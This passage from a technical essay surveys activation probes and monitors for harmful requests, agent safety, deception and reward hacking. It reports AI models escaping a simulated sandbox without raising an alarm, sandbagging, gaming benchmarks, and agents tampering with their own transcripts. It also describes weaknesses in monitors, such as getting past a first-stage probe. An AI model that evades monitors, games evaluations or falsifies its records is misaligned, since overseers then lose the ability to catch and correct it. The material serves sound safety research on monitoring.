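The lie probe in the first worked example flagged more true answers than lies, and this problem gets worse when harm is rarer. Suppose that 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and that a monitor catches 95% of harmful requests and flags 1% of harmless ones. Among a million requests, 100 are harmful, and the monitor catches 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless requests, so only 95 of its 10,094 alarms are right, or 0.94%. In general, if a share $\pi$ of requests is harmful, and the monitor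 flags a share $t$ of the harmful ones and $f$ of the harmless ones, the share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

For half of the alarms to be right in this example, the monitor could flag only about 1 in 10,500 harmless requests.

A cheaper solution is to run a second classifier on the flagged requests. If it has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first's, it flags 90 of the 95 harmful requests and 100 of the 9,999 harmless ones. About 47% of the final alarms are then correct, and the second classifier runs on only 1% of the traffic. The gain is smaller if the two classifiers tend to make the same mistakes.

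Kramár and colleagues used a cascade of this kind with two thresholds. It uses the probe's classification when the score is very low or very high, and sends the cases in between to a Gemini model. Sending about 8% of cases to Gemini Flash gave a lower weighted error than using either the probe or Flash alone. One version had a lower error than Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost. However, the uncertainty ranges are wide, and they overlap for most of the settings compared.

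Anthropic uses a similar system to detect conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear probe that reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 while it writes. If the probe's score crosses a threshold, a separate classifier, fine-tuned from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, also scores the conversation. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's.

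Training such a probe is complicated by the fact that each label covers a whole conversation, although most of a harmful conversation may be harmless. Cunningham and colleagues first average the token scores over 16 tokens, which prevents a single odd token from raising an alarm. They then give each position $t$ a weight in the training loss proportional to

$$e^{\bar z_t}$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score. Positions with low scores hardly count, so the loss does not push the probe to call the harmless opening of a harmful conversation harmful. A high score anywhere in a harmless conversation counts heavily.

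Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a test of the two-stage system on real traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, which cleared more than 99% of it, so the system flagged only 0.05% of queries. If 1 query in 10,000 were harmful, at most a fifth of these flags could be right. Even so, far fewer people would be affected than if the system had refused everything the probe sent to the second stage. The system increases computation by about 1%, according to the paper.

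The probe also made the verdicts more accurate. On about 7,000 exchanges in which testers had tried to get harmful information, its scores were less correlated with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores were with each other. Combining the probe with a text classifier worked better than combining the two text classifiers. This is consistent with Gao's result that activations add no information beyond the text, because a small text classifier extracts only part of what the text contains.

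Anthropic compares the probe's signal to Claude's "gut intuitions", which suggests that the model itself recognises the harm. But the figures from real traffic would be just as good if the signal were a by-product. Good average figures can also hide a weakness in the cascade. As the earlier Anthropic study warns, a request that the first stage scores as clearly harmless never reaches the stronger classifier, so an attacker may only need to get past the probe.

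### Harmful requests and harmless ones on the same topic

Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did. This could happen if the probe partly detects a request's topic. Harmful requests tend to concern certain topics, so a probe trained to separate them from everyday requests can do well without distinguishing them from legitimate work on the same topics.

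Schwarz tested this with five language models. The probes used the difference between average activations for 100 harmful requests and 100 ordinary instructions, and their thresholds were set to catch about 95% of a second group of harmful requests. On other broad collections of harmful and harmless requests, the probes had an AUROC between 0.996 and 0.999. Schwarz then applied the same probes and thresholds to 70 pairs of requests. The requests in each pair had the same topic and a similar form, but one asked for something harmful and the other for legitimate help.

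The AUROC fell to between 0.70 and 0.86. The probes still caught 94–100% of the harmful requests, but they also flagged 69–99% of the harmless ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probe flagged 69 of the 70 harmless requests.

The harmful request nevertheless had the higher score in 83–93% of the pairs. But a monitor scores one request at a time against a single threshold, which may not separate harmful from harmless requests even if the order within each pair is right. Suppose the harmful and harmless requests about malware score 8 and 7, and those about fraud score 5 and 4. The order is right in both pairs, but any threshold low enough to catch the harmful request about fraud also flags the harmless one about malware. Even when Schwarz chose new thresholds using some of the pairs, the two error rates still averaged 23–33% on the others.

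The activations did contain the distinction, since new probes trained on matched pairs recovered it in all three models where Schwarz tried this. Simple classifiers that used only sequences of words or letters also lost accuracy on the pairs, so the problem was not specific to activations. The probes had learned a cue from the original examples that worked well enough on broad collections but failed when topics matched.

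*False Sense of Security* (2025) found an even larger loss in accuracy. Its probes for malicious requests were more than 98% accurate on test data like their training data, but their accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on other datasets. Both results suggest that passing an ordinary held-out test does not show that a by-product signal is enough.

Harm in these cases depends largely on the text, so developers can fix such failures by collecting better examples. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes one such fix, although it does not say whether the classifiers include probes. At launch, the system passed almost all biology questions to a weaker model. Anthropic consulted experts, rewrote the rules that define which questions to allow, and retrained the classifier on new data. In its tests, the number of questions passed to the weaker model fell by about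 85%. This fix was possible because people could read the questions and decide which ones the model should answer.

### Turning scores into alarms for agents

An agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a web browser. A monitor may check it at every step, and each check is another chance for a false alarm. If each check has a probability $p$ of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in $n$ checks is

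$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each check has a false alarm probability of $p = 5\%$ and the checks are independent, a task with ten checks has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. The chance is lower if false alarms tend to occur together. Gao therefore argues that researchers should count false alarms per task, since a false alarm on any check affects the whole task for the person who reviews it or whose work is interrupted.

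Gao tested monitors in four settings. In one, the monitor had to detect high-stakes requests, where the stakes are a property of the text. In the other three, it had to predict future behaviour, such as whether a model would refuse a request. That behaviour isn't in the text the monitor reads, but researchers can label it once it has happened.

In one of these settings, an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B read tool output containing a planted malicious instruction. A probe that used the average activation to predict whether the agent would follow the instruction had an AUROC of 0.92 over individual attempts. Each case had ten attempts, and Gao set a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5% of cases. At that threshold, the probe caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instruction at least once.

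This can happen even when the AUROC is high. If 6% of safe attempts score higher than every unsafe attempt and the other 94% score lower than every unsafe attempt, the AUROC is 0.94. But a threshold that flags at most 5% of safe attempts has to be higher than all the unsafe scores, so it catches no unsafe attempts. When harm is rare, the few safe cases with the highest scores matter much more than the average ranking.

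Thresholds can also fail to carry over to new tasks. In the same setting, Gao chose a threshold for another probe that should have kept false alarms below 10%, but the rate on the test cases was 19%. The setting had fewer cases with unsafe attempts than the minimum of 40 Gao had planned for, so Gao does not draw a firm conclusion about detection from it.

Certifying a low false alarm rate also takes a minimum number of safe cases. Suppose a developer sets the threshold at the highest score among $m$ independent safe cases. The probability that the actual false alarm rate exceeds 5% is then at most $0.95^m$, which drops below 5% at $m = 59$. For a limit of 10%, 29 cases are enough. One of Gao's settings, which used a web-browsing agent, had only 23 suitable cases, so the rule set no threshold. Gao reports this as an abstention, because a monitor that never raises an alarm would otherwise appear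 to have a perfect false alarm rate.

None of the four settings met all of Gao's conditions for a valid alarm rule, but Gao improved detection in two of them by adding activations to a text-based monitor. Detection of high-stakes requests at the 5% limit rose from 38% to 64%, and detection of upcoming refusals rose from 61% to 72%.

### When the developer updates the model

Developers usually don't retrain a monitor when they update the model. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested this practice by training linear probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B and applying them unchanged to updated versions. The probes were meant to detect harmful requests, high stakes, personal information, and unsafe requests among similar safe ones.

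Quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer digits to save memory, lowered the probes' AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1–3% of the combinations of model, probe, layer and update that Duan tested. Fine-tuning with adapters, small sets of additional weights, lowered it by that much in 43–54% of combinations, depending on the method, and about 14% ended with an AUROC below 0.7.

Large drops were most common for the personal information probes, occurring in 57% of all combinations, compared with 36% for the harmful request probes and 8% for the probes that separated unsafe requests from similar safe ones. Detection could also fall seriously when AUROC changed little. For harmful requests, the median AUROC fell by only 0.024, but the share caught at a 1% false alarm rate fell by a median of 10 percentage points.

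A probe may not last longer just because it reads a signal that the model uses. As the example of rotated units showed, a network can represent a variable along a new direction and compute the same results if its later weights change to match. Fine-tuning can change the signal and those later weights together while the probe's weights stay fixed, so a dedicated mechanism could survive an update that makes a probe for it useless. The differences between Duan's probes do not test whether reading a signal the model uses makes a probe last longer, partly because some of the fine-tuning directly changed how the models handled personal information.

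Duan's repairs suggest that the signals had mostly moved rather than disappeared. Probes retrained on the updated models regained a median of 98% of the lost performance. Duan also repaired probes without labels, by running the same texts through the old and new models and fitting a matrix $A$ that turns each new activation $h'$ into an approximation of the old one. Applying the old probe to $Ah'$ is equivalent to giving it the new weights $A^{\top}w$. In a separate set of tests, this method repaired all 111 combinations that needed it, by the modest standard of recovering at least half of the lost AUROC. The probes for harmful requests recovered fully, with an AUROC of about 0.95 both before the updates and after the repair.

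Activations can also change slightly when nobody has updated the model, because rounding can depend on the number format and on how many requests a server processes together. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured the effect on probes for film reviews and spam in three models. Different settings changed only 0.076% of the probes' verdicts at the end of the prompt.

The effect was larger once the models began generating text. Rounding sometimes changed which of two almost equally likely tokens ranked first, and the text then continued differently. At the twentieth generated token, verdicts changed in 12.9% of cases where the text had diverged, but in only 0.15% of cases where it had not. So the probes were stable, but were sometimes applied to different texts. Khatri notes that monitors for rare harm may be more sensitive to rounding, because these two tasks were easy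 and left most examples far from the threshold.

### Drift in the brain and what a spread-out code protects

Neural decoders have a similar problem when the activity they read changes. In some brain areas, the set of neurons that responds to a particular place or smell changes over days or weeks, even though the animal's behavior stays the same. Neuroscientists call this representational drift. Recordings also change when electrodes shift or cells die. Engineers therefore recalibrate many brain-machine interfaces by asking the user to attempt known movements and refitting the decoder to the new activity.

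A brain can also adapt to its decoder. In the experiment where Ganguly and Carmena removed neurons from the interface, the monkeys had learned to use a decoder with fixed weights. They could adjust because they saw the cursor and earned rewards for moving it correctly. A language model normally gets no such feedback from its monitor, so the developer has to make all the adjustments.

Model developers have some advantages over engineers working on brain-computer interfaces. A fine-tuned model changes at a known time, and the old version is still available. Duan's repair compared the old and new activations for the same texts. Engineers can't return a brain to an earlier state to make the same comparison. To recalibrate an interface without known movements, they have to rely on patterns that persist in the activity, such as which neurons tend to fire together.

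Spreading a signal over many units protects a probe against the loss of some of them, but not against a change that affects all of them together. In the equal-shares layer of 1,000 units from the dropping curves, a new probe on half of the units was still right 98.3% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the whole layer. Now suppose that no unit disappears but fine-tuning rotates the signal's direction by an angle $\theta$, while the noise stays equal in all directions. The old probe's $d'$ falls from 6 to

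$$6\cos\theta$$

At 60 degrees, $d'$ is 3, and the probe is right 93% of the time even with the best threshold. At 90 degrees, it performs at chance, although a retrained probe would again be right 99.9% of the time. The number of units does not change this result. More units would not have helped Schwarz's probes either, because thousands of units can all carry the topic of a request without any of them helping the probe recognise harm.

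## Monitors for deception and other hidden states

A deception monitor has to detect a state that the model's text may not reveal. These monitors are becoming more valuable as models do more reasoning without writing it down.

The usual way to oversee an AI agent is to have a second language model review its actions and the reasoning it writes while planning them, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties this monitoring relies on are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

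凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on these tests, reports some of the results. Without writing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed only problems that would take up to about 6 minutes. In another test, models tried to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that limits what they can do, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the escapes that Claude Mythos 5.2 attempted succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which it refused to try.

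AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists activations among four things that overseers can examine, along with written reasoning, external actions and messages between agents. The experts AISI interviewed disagreed about whether future models will reason entirely in their internal state. If they do, overseers will have no written reasoning to review, and monitors that read activations will have to make up for its absence. *Loss of oversight*, a forum post on AISI's report, notes that developers are starting to use linear probes in some products. Its example is Kramár and colleagues' probes, which detect a property of the user's text, an easier target than deception.

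### Labels for a hidden state

Training a probe requires labelled examples, and the label "deceptive" depends on what the model knew and was trying to do. Researchers cannot observe either directly, so they tell a model to lie, assign it the role of a liar, or set up a scenario in which it would gain by lying. Each method changes other things besides the intent to deceive.

| Example | Instruction to deceive | False statement | Attempt to mislead |
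|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary honest answer | no | no | no |
| Lie told on instruction | yes | yes | yes |
| Honest mistake | no | yes | no |
| Actor's line in a rehearsal | no | yes | no |
| Unprompted lie | no | yes | yes |
| True but misleading answer | no | no | yes |

Suppose a researcher trains a probe on ordinary honest answers and on lies the model was instructed to tell. The three columns agree for all of these examples, so the probe may learn any of the three. Unprompted lies and misleading truths would help to separate the columns, and these cases matter most for monitoring. They are also the hardest to collect, because the model has to produce them on its own and someone has to establish what information it had.

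Published benchmarks can get this wrong. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, checked the 150 scenarios in DeceptionBench. In 27 of them, at least one version of the prompt left out a fact that the model needed to know to deceive anyone. In one scenario, a client asks the model to show the tax authority a certificate for a $50,000 donation. The client never made the donation, but that fact is only in the benchmark's answer key, not in the prompt. A model that hands over the certificate would count as deceptive even though it had no reason to doubt the certificate.

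### Probes trained on instructions and role-play

The best-known deception probes come from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai et al., 2025). *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain et al., 2026) describes how the main one works. Each training pair contains the same factual statement, such as one about the size of the blue whale, after two different prompts, one telling the model to pretend to be an honest person and the other a deceptive one. The researchers insert the statement as if the model had written it. They then fit a logistic regression to predict, from the activation at each token, which prompt preceded the statement.

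They leave out the last five tokens, so the statement usually breaks off before it becomes true or false. The two halves of a pair contain the same words and differ only in the instruction, so a probe can still use the instruction as a cue, but not falsehood.

A second probe used short role-play scenes in which a character had a reason either to tell the truth or to deceive someone. A third used only one question, "Are you being deceptive?", and took the difference between the activations for the answers "Yes" and "No".

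The instruction probe had an AUROC above 0.96 on tests that included concealed insider trading and sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on an evaluation. In the insider trading scenario, the model deceived without being told to, so a probe that had only learned to recognise the wording of the instruction would have failed. The probe's success there suggests that it detects a signal common to instructed and unprompted deception. That signal could be part of the mechanism that produces deception or a by-product of it. However, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may respond to topics related to deception, and the insider trading story contains many of these. Running the probe on honest answers in equally suspicious stories would test for this. If the probe did not flag those answers, overwriting its signal during a run would show whether the model depends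 on it.

### Falsehoods that deceive nobody

Gupta and colleagues tested the instruction and role-play probes on text that contained falsehoods or another feature typical of lies, but no attempt to mislead. They used the original probes for Llama 3.3 70B. Every example counted as honest, so every alarm was a false positive.

| Type of text | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| Sarcastic statements | 87–100% |
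| A game of "wrong answers only" | 87–100% |
| Counterfactual statements | 87–100% |
| An actor reciting a lie in rehearsal | 87–100% |
| A visiting alien's view of the Earth | below 36% |
| Paraphrase of a lie from a story | below 36% |
| Translation of a lie from a story | below 36% |
| A medieval peasant's beliefs | 4% (instruction probe), 96% (role-play probe) |

In the rehearsal set, the model plays a student and recites a line supplied by the user, such as "My grandmother had urgent surgery last week." Both probes flagged most of these recitals, even though the user knew the lines were scripted. The probes flagged far fewer translations, although a translated lie is just as false as a recited one. Falsehood alone therefore cannot explain the results, and the framing of the task evidently matters too.

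The alien's low rate may be partly due to its answers. In the example Gupta and colleagues print, it correctly names Russia as the largest country. The peasant instead claims that the human eye can see evil spirits. The two probes disagree almost completely on the peasant's answers, which would be surprising if both had found the same mechanism for deception.

These results favour the explanation that the probes learned cues from their training data. But the sets contain no real lies, so we can't tell whether real lies would score higher still. A style such as sarcasm might raise all scores, and a new threshold could then help. Gupta and colleagues also averaged the scores over whole responses, whereas the instruction probe was trained on unfinished statements. A better test would use matched pairs, with the student speaking the same line once in a rehearsal and once to a teacher who will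 believe it. If the two scores did not differ, the probe would be responding to the line and not to the attempt to mislead.

### Earlier probes and characters with false beliefs

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, used role-play for a broader test. They wrote prompts for 15 characters whose beliefs contradict established facts, including a flat-earther, an astronomer who believes that the Sun circles the Earth, and a loyal party member from Orwell's *1984*. Each character got about 100 questions with a yes-or-no answer. Three language models answered every question twice, once as the character and once as an ordinary assistant, which gave 8,916 responses in all.

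Von Klinski and colleagues count a character's false answer as a lie if it contradicts what the same model consistently says as an assistant. They chose this definition for practical reasons, since a user who reads that the Earth is flat gets the same false information whether or not the character means to mislead. Gupta and colleagues would count many of the same answers as honest, because the character has no wish to mislead. So a probe that flags 96% of a medieval peasant's beliefs fails Gupta and colleagues' test but would do well on von Klinski and colleagues'. Improving the probe can't resolve this disagreement, so a developer has to decide first what the monitor is for.

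The researchers tested eight probes from earlier work and a new one of their own. They first scored each answer under the prompt that had produced it. Most probes did well, but they could have succeeded just by distinguishing the characters' prompts from the assistant's, so the researchers then placed both answers under the character's prompt. A third test separated truth from following instructions. For example, the model had to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets, and the test compared the probe's scores for "(13)", which is correct but breaks the rule, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows it.

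The table gives the AUROC for some of the probes in Llama 3.3 70B. An AUROC above 0.5 means that true answers tend to get a more truthful score than false ones, and an AUROC below 0.5 means the reverse.

| Training data of the probe | Each answer under its own prompt | Both under the character's prompt | Obedience test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
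| Role-play with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Replies to the question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| One question, "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.046 |
| The new probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

All but one of the earlier probes scored below chance on the obedience test. The exception was the probe built from "Are you being deceptive?", whose direction its makers had reversed. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that training teaches models to be honest, so a lie usually also breaks a rule, and probes learn to detect the broken rule. A larger training set did not help, since the probe that scored 0.032 had by far the largest, with almost 130,000 responses.

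Two further tests separated truth from other cues. One showed the model examples in which false answers earned points, which made the false answer more probable than the true one. The other gave the model a character who privately held a false belief, but did not tell the model to express that belief. Every earlier probe failed at least one of the three tests.

The new probe is also linear and differs mainly in its training data. Von Klinski and colleagues added questions for which the prompt demanded the wrong answer, which made the false answer both the obedient and the probable one. With this training, the probe's perfect scores on the obedience and probability tests are unsurprising. Its score of 0.976 on the characters' answers is better evidence, because the training data contained no such characters.

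These results strongly suggest that the earlier probes picked up a misleading cue. The new probe seems to track what the assistant would consider true, so it would probably also flag an actor reciting lines. Testing whether the models use the new probe's signal would require an ablation like the one Tiwari and colleagues ran on another truth probe.

Other cues probably remain. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all three cue tests, but its AUROC was only 0.171 when both answers appeared under the character's prompt.

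### Different kinds of deception

Natarajan and colleagues asked whether one probe can detect all kinds of deception. In Gemma 2 9B, they fitted 2,000 probes like the instruction probe, varying the pair of instructions, the factual statements, the layer and the choice of tokens. The instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in the probes' performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the statements and 0.6% for the tokens. In Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions accounted for 71.0%.

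They conclude that such probes detect the intent to deceive rather than the content of a statement. But the result would look much the same if the probes detected the instruction itself. The two classes differ only in the instruction, so changing it changes whatever the probe can learn.

Next, they wrote instruction pairs for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment, forgery and telling white lies, and tested the probes on ten sets of responses. The original instructions gave an average AUROC of 0.689. The single probe that did best on separate validation examples raised it to 0.721. Picking the best of the 16 for each test set raised it to 0.797.

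The larger gain is too optimistic as a forecast because the researchers picked each probe after seeing its score on the test set. The best of 16 scores will usually beat the average even if the differences are due to luck. Two checks suggest that luck is not the whole explanation. When the researchers chose a probe on half of a test set, it also came first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. They also generated new examples of each kind of deception. On these, the matching probe ranked in the top three in 8 of the 16 cases, compared with about three expected by chance, and it beat the original probe in 12.

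The largest improvement, from 0.374 to 0.697, was on a set in which the prompt pressures the model to deny something it knows. The best probe on this set came from instructions about lying under pressure. The original probe scored below chance, so it tended to rate true answers as more deceptive than lies. In one case, the prompt tells the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, even by leaving things out. The model answers truthfully about the 737 MAX, but the original probe flags the answer as deceptive. This fits the findings of von Klinski and colleagues, since the truthful answer goes against the prompt.

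Probes trained directly on examples from a test set had an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. The activations therefore contain enough information to separate the classes, although some of it may be about features specific to each set.

The gain from matching could mean that a model has several mechanisms for deception, or that different kinds of deception come with different cues. The second seems at least as likely, given how strongly the instructions shape the probes. Scores from six of the 16 probes also had an average correlation of 0.85, so the probes do not represent 16 separate mechanisms. If concealment and bluffing have separate mechanisms, removing the signal for concealment should reduce concealment without changing bluffing.

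### Instructed and unprompted deception

Most training data consist of instructed lies, so it matters a great deal whether these can stand in for unprompted ones. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared the two in Llama 3.1 70B. Every prompt contained a scenario, a fact and a question about the fact. In the instructed version, the prompt told the model to be honest, to invent something or to leave something out. In the unprompted version, the scenario only gave the model a reason to deceive, and another language model judged whether it had done so. Luikham labelled 120 responses by hand, and the judge's labels matched his 85% of the time for inventions and 82% for omissions.

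Probes transferred in both directions, but better in one than in the other. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on honest and deceptive answers.

| Training examples | Test examples | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 100% |
| Unprompted | Instructed | 98.0% |
| Unprompted | Unprompted | 93.4% |
| Instructed | Unprompted | 89.3% |

The 89.3% comes from the best combination of tokens, with the probe trained on the end of the prompt and applied to the response. Probes trained to classify the type of deception as well did much worse. After training on instructed examples, they recognised only 16% of unprompted inventions and 39% of unprompted omissions. A developer who can collect unprompted lies should therefore train on those. Luikham suggests that unprompted lies leave subtler traces, so a probe that can detect them also detects the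 obvious ones, or that noisier labels keep the probe from relying on details of one setting.

The directions that separated honest from deceptive responses were partly aligned. Luikham found that the cosine of the angle between them was 0.52 for inventions and 0.44 for omissions, compared with about 0.01 expected for unrelated directions in this model. These cosines correspond to angles of about 59 and 64 degrees. In the earlier example with equal noise in every direction, an angle of 60 degrees halved a probe's $d'$.

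Luikham also added these directions to the activations while the model was writing. The direction from instructed inventions raised the judge's average score for invention in unprompted scenarios from 6 to 85 out of 100. Subtracting it turned 97% of the unprompted inventions into honest answers, compared with an average of 35% for random directions, though the number of cases was small.

This is the best evidence in these studies for something like a mechanism, because changing the signal changed behaviour in the expected way. But the most effective directions came from the last token of the prompt, and a monitor would not read those directions, because at that token the instructed and unprompted directions were almost unrelated and a probe could hardly tell whether an unprompted lie was coming (53% balanced accuracy).

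Another explanation is that the added direction works like an instruction. The instructed direction is the difference between prompts that demand deception and prompts that demand honesty, so subtracting it may amount to telling the model to be honest. That could stop a lie without changing whatever caused it. To distinguish the two explanations, a researcher could take a run in which the model lies unprompted, replace only the signal in its response with the value from a closely matched honest run, and see whether the model then tells the truth.

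### Choosing directions that carry over

A probe can also fail because it overweights the wrong directions. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B using role-play scenes and applied them to three other datasets. The AUROC was 0.874 when the model had to confirm or deny insider trading, 0.706 when it had to report on its trading, and 0.606 for sandbagging.

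They then examined the top 100 principal components of the role-play activations, the directions along which those activations varied most. Probes trained on the new sets using only these components had an AUROC between 0.87 and 0.95, so the components contained information that the role-play probe had failed to use.

They selected components one at a time, always adding the one that most improved performance on part of the new set, and then scored the probe on the rest of that set. The search stopped after 8 to 15 components on average. Probes restricted to these components, with weights still learned from role-play alone, performed nearly as well on the two hard sets as probes trained on the new data. Probes restricted to the components with the largest weights in the original role-play probe did no better than probes using the full activation.

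This search needs labelled examples of the new kind of deception, which a developer usually won't have. Yoo and Skapars therefore tried a method that doesn't need them. For each component, they took the role-play examples with the highest and lowest values and had a language model describe the difference and rate how well it should carry over to other situations. A probe on the 19 components with the top rating reached 0.881 for the trading reports, which closed 78% of the gap between the original probe and the search. For sandbagging, it reached only 0.662 and closed 25% of the gap.

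These results favour a mixture of explanations. The original probe relied partly on features specific to role-play, but the activations also contained a contrast that appears in several kinds of deception. Yoo and Skapars did not remove the chosen components from a running model, so the contrast may be a by-product rather than a cause of deception. A common mechanism would be much more likely if removing them reduced both role-play lies and false trading reports without affecting unrelated tasks.

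### Reward hacking, where outsiders can check the labels

The case for monitoring hidden states is stronger when other evidence can establish what happened. In reward hacking, for example, an agent scores well on a task without doing what the task was meant to require, perhaps by finding the answer key or exploiting a faulty test. An investigator can check whether the agent opened a forbidden file or copied a known solution without first determining what it believed.

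Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports on probes for reward hacking. Goodfire sells interpretability products, so it has a commercial interest in the result. Its researchers studied three of the most capable open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common benchmarks for agents. They found reward hacking in 50–96% of the runs. Their examples include copying memorised solutions, but also recognising an evaluation and reasoning about hidden tests, which not everyone would call cheating.

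The researchers found the signal by subtracting average activations on simple artificial code examples. They then searched ordinary internet text for the passages that activated it most strongly. One was about manufacturers who design computers to be fast only during speed tests. Another described a program meant to turn aerial photographs into maps and back, which cheated by using a nearly invisible pattern to hide information it would need later.

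These passages look nothing like the training examples, which is good evidence that the direction does not just respond to a cue in the style of the code. It seems to represent something general about gaming a measure. But both passages describe cheating by others, so the direction might activate whenever a model reads about cheating or honestly reviews another agent's work. The word "know" in Goodfire's title suggests that the model applies this concept to its own behaviour, which the evidence does not show.

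Goodfire reports that the probes caught hacks that language models reading the agents' written reasoning had missed, and that the probes generalized well beyond their training data. The first result is more important for oversight because it suggests the two kinds of monitor make different mistakes. Written records can also be unreliable. According to Goodfire, the OpenAI agents that broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026 to find out how to cheat on an evaluation also tried to tamper with their own transcripts.

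A probe would be useful for Goodfire's purposes even if its signal were a by-product. The company proposes pausing suspicious runs and finding faulty tasks that encourage hacking, and people can check the alarms in both cases. Because hacking is so common in these runs, false alarms would also be a smaller problem than they are for rare harms. However, a model's activations can change under pressure from a monitor.

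To test whether the probes respond to the topic of cheating, one could run them on agents that discuss cheating while working honestly, such as an agent asked to find weaknesses in a test. If the probes did not fire on those runs, that would suggest that they track the agent's own conduct. One could then remove the direction during runs in which the agent would normally cheat. If the agent then solved the tasks properly, and removing other directions of similar importance had no such effect, the signal would be part of how the model cheats.
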